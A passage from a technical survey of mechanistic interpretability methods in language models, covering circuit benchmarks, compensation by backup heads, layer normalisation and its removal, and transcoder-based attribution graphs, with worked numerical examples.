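This measures the effect of one path exactly, but the effects of separate paths don't sum to the effect of removing the whole input, so IPE doesn't restore the sum over paths. In the earlier example with x = −1, the first layer adds −2x and the second adds max(0, stream), for an output of 2. Removing each of the four paths on its own changes the output by +1 for the straight path, −2 for the path through only the first layer, +1 for the path through only the second, and −1 for the path through both. These changes sum to −1, but removing the input entirely lowers the output from 2 to 0, a change of −2.

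There are too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues build paths backwards from the logits and extend only those whose effect so far exceeds a threshold. They assume that a longer path matters no more than the part already built. This assumption can fail if two large contributions cancel in the same component, because the search may drop that component before finding either contribution. On the indirect-object task, their search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

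### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks, with different counterfactual prompts and different scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with fixed counterfactual prompts for each task. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Faithfulness is

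f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 0 recovers nothing, and one with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the model.

Mueller and colleagues use separate metrics for two aims that earlier work had often mixed, finding parts that help with the task and finding circuits that behave like the model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures the first as the average of f over circuits of different sizes, where higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures the second as the average distance between f and 1, where lower is better. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach f = 1.4, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD because f is 0.4 away from 1.

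*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported the results of an open competition on the benchmark. For the indirect-object task, the table combines these scores with some from Brunello and colleagues. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
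| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Edges with stable signs | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, path replaced | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Two entries did well with simple improvements. One averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a method that learns which edges to remove. The other resampled the training prompts and discarded edges that appeared to help in some samples and hurt in others.

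IPE was among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but its CMD on Qwen was not much better than that of random edges. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few paths in Qwen, the deeper model. The benchmark also evaluates edges rather than paths, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths through it.

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits' logit difference is, on average, larger than the full model's. Such circuits may show which parts help, but they don't describe the model's behavior well. If a method scores 2.24 on CPR and 0.02 on CMD, the two scores must come from different circuits, because when f averages 2.24, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 1.24.

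Methods with low distances on the indirect-object task can have higher distances on other tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the harder set of school science questions, EAP scored 0.18 and the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.22 and 0.37, compared with 0.74 for random edges. None of the new competition methods had a score for this model and task.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check the edges directly. For this model, the score is the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one. In Arad and colleagues' results, the best gradient method scored 0.81 and random ranking scored 0.44.

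### Heads that compensate or erase

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The team called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the removal, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "Bob".

McGrath and colleagues named such compensation the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. Wang and colleagues suggested that the effect comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. Normalisation can also contribute, because removing a large output changes the scale of everything that remains.

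Ablating the name movers tests whether the model can do the task without them. Because other heads can compensate, ablation alone can make the name movers seem to hardly matter. Path patching to the logits holds the other heads fixed, which prevents this compensation, so it measures how much the name movers normally contribute.

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit because a description of the mechanism should fit both results. The circuit's boundary therefore depends on which heads they removed and which backup heads they kept. They kept those whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they called arbitrary.

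In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced the circuit from one unmodified run, which avoided triggering compensation. They split each attention score into a few large terms and looked for the earlier heads that contributed to them. A large contribution may not affect the answer, so they still tested the connections by intervention.

Later heads can also cancel what an earlier head wrote, which makes direct logit attribution misleading. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later head reads its output and adds −3. Direct logit attribution gives them scores of 4 and −3. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by only 1, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. The scores are correct for the direct paths but leave out the path from the first head through the second.

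Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one began to raise it. So their normal negative effect must depend partly on what the name movers write. Measuring the path from the name movers through the negative heads would reveal this dependence, as would comparing each head's direct and total effects.

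### Scores that depend on the ablation

The results of path patching and automatic search, including whether a head appears to matter, depend on what replaces the removed activation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrated this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. When they added random noise to the number before it reached one head, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they substituted a different number, it fell only to 88.0%. They suggested that the head helps detect that a number is present, but not which number it is.

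The same problem affects the benchmark scores, which all come from tests with counterfactual prompts. EAP with counterfactual values had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, but 0.29 when it used average activations to choose the edges. IPE's CMD fell from 0.28 to 0.02 when Brunello and colleagues replaced paths instead of removing them, as they had expected, because replacement matches how the benchmark tests circuits. A method can therefore score better because it suits the test, even if its circuit doesn't describe the model any better.

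Miller and colleagues examine this sensitivity in their 2024 paper on faithfulness metrics. Mueller and colleagues credit that paper with the point that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If the counterfactual prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, for example, the circuit only has to explain why the model prefers the correct name to the random one. The benchmark fixes the counterfactual prompts so that everyone tests the same contrast. This makes the methods comparable, but a circuit that scores well may still fail on a different contrast.

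## Layer normalisation, the scale factor every path shares

GPT-2 small normalises the residual stream 25 times, once before each attention block and MLP layer and once before the unembedding. Path patching lets these steps recompute, but a sum over paths needs a formula for them. If x is the stream vector at one position,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r

Here μ, σ and r are the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the entries of x, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift, which are the same for every token. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

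### What folds into the weights

Most of layer normalisation is linear. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, C. Multiplying by γ is the same as multiplying by D, a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vector β is a constant. A weight matrix always comes next, whether in a head, an MLP layer or the unembedding, and it can absorb all three. If that matrix is W and its bias is b,

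W LayerNorm(x) + b = (W D C) x / σ + (W β + b)

For example, let x = (5, 1), γ = (2, 1) and β = (0, 1), and suppose the next layer has weights (3, 1) and no bias. The mean of x is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalising gives (1, −1). Multiplying by γ gives (2, −1), and adding β gives (2, 0), so the next layer outputs 6. In the folded version, the weights become (6, 1) after absorbing γ and (2.5, −2.5) after absorbing the subtraction of the mean, and β becomes a bias of 1. Applying these weights directly to x gives 10, and dividing by the standard deviation and adding the bias gives the same output, 10/2 + 1 = 6.

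Only the division by σ can't fold into the weights, because σ changes with the stream.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm cause the same difficulty because both divide by the size of a whole vector. In LayerNorm, σ is the root mean square of what remains after subtracting the mean. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less computation. It moves the centring into other parts of the network, so the new model is mathematically equivalent to the original.

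### One scale for many paths

Since σ is a single number, the division can be done before or after any matrix in a path. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat each normalisation as a reweighting of all the path terms that go through it. If head g feeds head h, the term for the pair is the usual product of matrices divided by σ at g's input, at h's input and at the final normalisation.

Attention scores pick up two scales, because the query and the key each come from a normalised vector:

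score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)

The current position's scale, σ_i, changes all its scores by the same factor, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter. The source position's scale, σ_j, can change which position gets the most attention.

This treatment makes paths through different layers hard to compare, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the matrices of two virtual attention heads, each formed from a pair of heads, both give 24 for the same token and logit. If the first pair reads from streams with scales of 1 and 2, it contributes 24/(1 × 2) = 12 before the final normalisation. If the second pair is deeper in the network and its scales are 4 and 6, it contributes 24/(4 × 6) = 1. The two pairs would rank equally if compared by their weights alone, and the ratio between their contributions could be different on another text.

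Contributions are easier to compare when they share all their remaining scales. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the final scale is roughly the same for all heads at a given step of text generation. The scale varies from step to step, but it doesn't change how the heads' direct contributions rank within a step.

One of the scales can be removed in the 2021 models because their streams started as token embeddings without position vectors. Elhage and colleagues could normalise every embedding in advance and then ignore that step, as they did for the skip-trigram tables. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings, so the same method would require a separate normalised embedding for every combination of token and position.

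### What a frozen scale gets wrong

Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the stream. Normalisation divides by the length of the total, which is 5, and the readout is the sum of the coordinates. (Using the root mean square instead would multiply every output by the same constant.) The output is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4. If we remove a component, the length changes too:

| Components present | True output | Output with the scale frozen at 5 |
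|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Only (3, 0) | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Only (0, 4) | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Removing the second component lowers the output by 0.4, but calculating the change with the scale frozen gives a fall of 0.8. The first component still writes the same vector, but its contribution grows from 0.6 to 1.0 because the scale now depends on that vector alone.

The frozen contributions, 0.6 and 0.8, add up to the output of 1.4 and correctly describe where it came from on this input. But they rank the second component above the first, even though removing either one has the same effect.

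A component can also affect the output only through the scale. Suppose the stream has a third coordinate that the readout ignores, and a third component writes (0, 0, 12). The length is now 13, and the output falls from 1.4 to 7/13, or 0.54. With the scale frozen at 13, the third component's contribution is 0, but removing the component raises the output by 0.86.

Researchers who build linear graphs usually accept these errors. Chen and colleagues hold σ constant so that the contributions they calculate add up. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, freezes only the denominator and lets the mean vary, because subtracting the mean is already linear.

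### Normalisation and self-repair

The change of scale can look like the Hydra effect, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text instead of a single task. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

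self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to about 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer. Self-repair in the last layer is surprising because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no other head or MLP reads what the last layer's heads write. Only the final normalisation can compensate when one of those heads is removed.

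For such a head, Rushing and Nanda derived the exact change in the logit. If S is the scale before the ablation, S′ is the scale after it and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In the worked example, S is 5, S′ is 3, the logit is 1.4 and ΔDE is −0.8. The formula gives 0.93 − 1.33 = −0.4, as before. The first term, 0.93, is the self-repair from amplifying what was already there. It is usually the larger correction in a real model, because the whole logit tends to be much bigger than one head's direct effect.

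Under the formula, self-repair occurs when the ablation shrinks the stream, which it usually does. A head that strongly favours the correct token tends to write in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the total. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99% with the average output and 100% with zeros. Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, since it widens a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits by 0.2.

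In the same model, replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit had been positive. Someone relying on that ablation alone would conclude that the head was harmful.

The share of self-repair that comes from normalisation is harder to determine. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30%, which they sometimes describe as a share of all self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, the quantity they actually calculated. For each token, they divided the self-repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, then capped the result between 0 and 100% because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. They point out that the average could be 30% because normalisation more than cancels the direct effect on 30% of tokens. They treat the number as a sign that the effect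 is real rather than as a precise estimate.

Some compensation has causes other than normalisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit with every normalisation scale frozen at its original value. The known backup heads kept 81% of their growth. Freezing also made them easier to distinguish from other heads, raising the score for identifying them from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

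Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale during an ablation. Freezing the scale leads to a wrong prediction of what the model would output without a component, but it is useful for finding out how the later heads and MLP layers respond.

### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Normalisation would not be a problem for path analysis if a model could work without it. One option is batch normalisation, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it folds entirely into the weights. Elhage and colleagues suggested training transformers this way, but batch normalisation performs worse than layer normalisation in language models. Later researchers instead removed the normalisation from models that were already trained.

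Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ in GPT-2 small with a constant, its average over 16 texts. This goes further than the usual freezing, which uses the scales from the prompt under study and so leaves the output on that prompt unchanged. A single constant seemed plausible because σ varies little between texts, except at the first token and the end-of-text token.

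Making the change everywhere at once broke the model permanently. Its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. Removing the normalisations gradually while training continued did work:

1. Train for about 200 steps with every normalisation in place.
2. Replace σ with its constant in one MLP layer's normalisation, train briefly, and move on to the next layer.
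3. Do the same for the inputs to queries and keys, then for the inputs to values, which are more sensitive.
4. Replace the final normalisation.
5. Remove the separate constants that the first token and the end-of-text token had needed until then.

Removing the normalisation took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best version had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model given the same extra training but with its normalisation kept. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the loss was 2.900 without normalisation and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimated that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

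In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. They added a penalty to the training loss for differences in σ between positions. Without this penalty, the procedure had worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the normalisations together instead of one by one. Leaving out the learned weights, each one becomes

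g × x/r + (1 − g) × c × x

where g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. They choose the constant c so that the two parts match as closely as possible at the start. When g reaches 0, only multiplication by a constant remains, and it folds into the next matrix.

Kanavalau and colleagues found that the final normalisation has a separate function, which is to stop the model from lowering its loss by making the last stream vector longer. While this normalisation is in place, doubling the vector changes nothing. Without it, doubling the vector doubles every logit. If the correct token's logit is 2 higher than that of its only rival, its probability is 88%, and doubling the difference raises this to 98%. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits. To remove the final normalisation as well, they had to penalise vectors whose length moved away from a fixed target.

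The table shows losses on OpenWebText after fine-tuning:

| GPT-2 size | Normalisation kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

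Keeping only the final normalisation may be the best compromise for studying paths. All the paths that end at a given position then share one scale factor, so their contributions can be compared whichever layers they go through.

Some models without normalisation fail on unusual text, even though their typical loss is low. On The Pile, Baroni and colleagues' XL model had an average loss of 130 but a median of only 1.09, almost entirely because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Without the sequences containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, its average loss was 2.399, close to the 2.382 of the model with normalisation. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL models scored 2.53 and 2.65 on the full dataset, so removing normalisation doesn't have to cause these extreme failures.

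Heimersheim argued that if a model can adapt so easily, freezing the scale in circuit analysis probably doesn't hide much. Baroni and colleagues even concluded that layer normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". I think this is too strong, because a model that can learn to work without layer normalisation may still have been using it before. The ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models don't need normalisation to perform comparably.

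### What improves without normalisation

Direct logit attribution becomes exact when normalisation is removed. Baroni and colleagues compared it with a head's true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in GPT-2 small and 58% in the fine-tuned model that kept its normalisation. Without normalisation the error was 0%, which follows from the algebra. The same measure gives 75% in the worked example, where the frozen contributions are 0.6 and 0.8 and both true effects are 0.4.

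Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, did not improve. Researchers had expected it to, because normalisation can make the gradient misleading. In the worked example, changing the stream from (3, 4) to (−3, −4) changes the output from 1.4 to −1.4. This change is along the line of the original vector, but slightly lengthening or shortening that vector has no effect on the output, so the gradient in that direction is 0 and the estimated effect is 0.

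Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 indirect-object prompts. Attribution patching estimates were about as inaccurate without normalisation as with it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers an explanation, tracing most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch rather than to nonlinearity at the patched component.

The experiments also showed that some neurons in the last MLP layer of the original models, called confidence neurons, act through normalisation. They have large output weights but directly change all the logits by about the same amount, which the softmax ignores. They also lengthen the stream, so normalisation brings all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident. They work like the component that wrote (0, 0, 12) in the earlier example, so a graph with a frozen final scale would miss their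 effect too.

Ablating three confidence neurons raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons is only part of the reason.

Removing normalisation also changed how the model processes the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's stream vector grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without normalisation, its length stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the modified model may therefore work differently in the original.

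A model without normalisation is also easier to prove things about. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalisations from a model the size of GPT-2 small that already used piecewise-linear functions in place of softmax and GELU. This raised its loss by only 0.0087. Without the final normalisation, the difference between two logits is a linear function of the final stream, so it is easy to calculate how much the stream can change without changing which logit is larger. If the difference is 2 and its weights on the stream's coordinates are 1 and −3, changing each coordinate by less than 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 cannot reverse it.

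Somani replaced an attention head with a short program and proved that the resulting circuit chooses the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 test prompts. The proof does not cover the original trained model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) also replaces the scale with a constant and absorbs it into the weights, as a step towards translating whole transformers into programs.

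### Where the normalisation sits

These removal experiments used models that normalise the input to each block, as GPT-2 does. Other designs put normalisation elsewhere. With f for an attention block or MLP layer and N for normalisation, the main options are:

| Design | Update | Is the stream a plain sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (GPT-2) | x + f(N(x)) | Yes |
| Post-norm (the original transformer) | N(x + f(x)) | No |
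| Input and output norms (Gemma 2) | x + N(f(N(x))) | Yes, of normalised outputs |
| Output norm only (OLMo 2) | x + N(f(x)) | Yes, of normalised outputs |

In a post-norm model, each normalisation divides everything in the stream, so early contributions shrink repeatedly. Suppose the embedding is (3, 0) and the first block adds (0, 4). Dividing the sum by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the next block adds (2.4, 3.2), the total is (3, 4), and dividing by 5 again leaves (0.12, 0) of the embedding's original (3, 0).

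In post-norm models, we can't fold the learned normalisation weights into the next block alone, because the skip connection also carries the normalised stream. If we freeze the scales, we can still expand the model into paths, but skipping a block means multiplying by a matrix and dividing by a scale. Chen and colleagues built their method for pre-norm models and say that post-norm models such as BERT would need a different decomposition.

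*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes the newer designs in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, which normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. The learned weights of this output norm fold backwards into the matrix that produces the output. The division doesn't fold in, and it makes all the heads in a layer share a scale. If one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), their sum has length 5, so the layer adds (0.6, 0.8) to the stream. Removing the second head changes the first head's contribution from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0). Heads in the same layer are therefore separate terms in the sum only while this scale is frozen.

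OLMo 2 also normalises queries and keys, dividing each one by its own size. If q_i and k_j are the query and key before this step, then, leaving out constants and learned weights, the score is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (|q_i| |k_j|)

Dividing the query by its size |q_i| cancels any earlier division of the whole stream, since halving x_i also halves |q_i|. Another component's output can then affect the query's scale only if the query matrix reads it. The score still expands into pairs of paths when the query and key sizes are held fixed. The values are not divided this way, so the paths that carry information from one position to another stay the same.

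## Linear graphs that pass through the MLP layers, 2024 to 2026

Even a model without normalisation has MLP layers, and a linear path can't simply continue through their activation functions. Suppose two earlier components contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a neuron whose activation function is ReLU, or max(0, x). The neuron outputs max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) = 3.

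On this prompt, ReLU's multiplier is 1, so freezing it credits the two components with 3 and −2. If the second component contributed −4 on another prompt, the multiplier would be 0 and neither component would get any credit. Each of the 3,072 neurons in each GPT-2 small MLP layer has its own multiplier.

Another option is to end every path at a neuron and start new paths from there. Every edge is then linear, and ReLU acts only inside the nodes. But the graph is useful only if someone can say what each node represents.

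### From neurons to sparse features

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. An edge between two such neurons is hard to interpret because it could be about any of the concepts they share.

An early approach used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. But an SAE describes only the vectors before and after an MLP layer, not the layer itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that each feature typically combines many neurons, so the connection between an earlier feature and a later one may run through thousands of nonlinear functions.

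A gradient can measure this connection on one prompt, but the result may not hold on another. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from the gradient on that prompt whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname elsewhere might fail to.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which takes the layer's input x and predicts its output:

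z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A row of W_enc, the feature's encoder vector, determines how strongly the feature responds to x. The matching column of W_dec, its decoder vector, is what the feature writes to the stream. Training minimises

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term makes the transcoder imitate the layer. The second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

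The contribution of feature i to the input of a feature j in a later layer, at the same position, is then

z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only z_i depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 6 contributes 3, whatever else is in the text. (This leaves out routes through attention heads and other features, and takes the normalisation scale as given.)

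Transcoder features did not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. The researchers examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's loss at least as well as SAEs with a similar number of active features, although the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit transcoders.

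As a harder test, "Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" explained a feature in GPT-2 small without using any text that activated it. It traced the feature's strongest inputs back to earlier features, then multiplied those features' encoder vectors by the embedding matrix to see which tokens they respond to. The inputs were a semicolon at the current position and, before it, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. This suggested that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

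They also returned to the greater-than task, where path patching had shown that MLP 10 matters but not how it works. Its most important transcoder features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. When fewer than 24 units were kept, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the original model's performance, so these features explain MLP 10 only approximately.

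### Linear edges with a gate in each node

Ge, Zhu and colleagues reached a similar design in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), using transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. ReLU is an obstacle in an MLP layer, but they argued that it is acceptable in a transcoder because the transcoder's units are interpretable, so a path can stop at one of them and still make sense.

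With attention patterns fixed, the activation of each node in their graph is

a_u = ReLU(Σ_v k_vu a_v)

where k_vu is the weight of the edge from v to u. They call the graph strictly linear, which is true of the edges. The effect of one node on another several steps away can still change abruptly, because ReLU may switch off a node between them. The graph is also exact only for the model with transcoders in place. Whatever the transcoders and SAEs fail to reproduce enters as extra nodes that nobody can interpret, and Ge and colleagues remove these before searching for a circuit.

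They proved that the value of any output node equals the sum of the contributions from the nodes where paths begin. In the opening example, suppose an edge of weight 2 leads from the neuron to the output. The output is then 2, to which the two inputs contribute 6 and −4. This lets researchers score a subgraph without intervening on the model, so backup heads can't interfere. But the score measures how much of the graph's total the subgraph accounts for, not how the original model would respond to a change.

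One of their circuits in GPT-2 small tracks square brackets. In text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an early feature for opening brackets activates a later feature for being inside brackets, mostly through one attention head. At "3", just after the inner pair closes, the opening brackets contribute 314% of the later feature's activation. A feature for closing brackets subtracts most of the excess through the same head.

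Features can also distinguish mechanisms that use the same heads. GPT-2 small uses the same heads to predict "Mary" after both "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the version that starts "When Mary and John". In the first prompt, the name movers rely on a feature for a name that follows "and", while in the second, where "Mary" comes before "and", they rely on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on two prompts.

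### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often appears in several consecutive layers, each copy strengthening the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge such chains. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

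If x_k is the stream at layer k and y_k is the output of the original MLP there, then

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_k = Σ_{j ≤ k} D_{j→k} a_j

E_k contains the encoder vectors of layer k's features, and D_{j→k} contains the decoder vectors with which layer j's features write to layer k. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_k and y_k, summed over layers, plus a penalty of

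λ Σ tanh(c × |D_i| × a_i)

over all features i, where |D_i| is the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. Since tanh levels off at 1, a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger, and the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

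On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

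### Two replacement models

A trained CLT can stand in for the MLP layers in two ways, and only one of them gives a linear graph.

| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts it covers | Any | One |
| MLP outputs | The CLT's reconstruction | The reconstruction plus its error on this prompt |
| Attention patterns | Recomputed | Frozen |
| Normalisation denominators | Recomputed | Frozen |
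| Agreement with the original | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts | Identical output on this prompt |

The 50% comes from the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text as a whole. Errors also accumulate across layers, because an error in one layer gives later layers inputs unlike those the CLT was trained on.

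The local replacement model avoids this by adding a constant error term to the CLT's output at each MLP layer. If the layer outputs (5, 1) and the CLT predicts (4, 3), the error term is (1, −2). With these terms and the frozen attention patterns and denominators, every activation and logit matches the original model's.

This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't measure how good the features are. A CLT whose features were always zero would also match exactly, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP layer. It matters how much of the computation goes through features rather than error terms, and whether the local model still behaves like the original after a change.

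### Edge weights as sums of paths

An attribution graph shows the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A = a_s w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. If d_k is the vector that s writes at layer k, and e_t is the encoder vector of t, then

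w = Σ_k d_kᵀ J_k e_t

J_k is a sum over all paths from layer k, at the position of s, to the layer and position of t. Each path goes through attention heads and residual connections but no other MLP features. Its term in the sum is a product of one factor per layer, which is the identity matrix if the path skips the heads, or a head's attention weight times its W_OV matrix if it goes through one. Frozen normalisation denominators rescale these terms. This is the path expansion used for attention-only models in 2021, applied between two features.

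The researchers send one gradient backwards from each target, blocking it at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. This gives the weights of all the target's incoming edges at once, so they don't have to list the paths.

For example, suppose s has an activation of 4 and sits at an earlier position than t. One head attends to it with weight 0.5, and a unit of s carried through that head's W_OV matrix adds 1 to the input of t. A second head attends with weight 0.2, and its matrix gives −0.5. Ignoring normalisation,

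w = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.4

A = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6

Suppose the other edges into t are 0.9 from a token embedding, −0.7 from another feature and 0.2 from an error term. The total, 1.6 + 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 2, is the pre-activation of t, the number that goes into JumpReLU. The edges add up to the pre-activation because t reads the stream with a fixed vector, the stream is a sum of everything written to it, and every step that carries those outputs to t is now linear. Any biases add a constant. Yang, Xiong and colleagues write the same rule as h_t = Σ A in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026).

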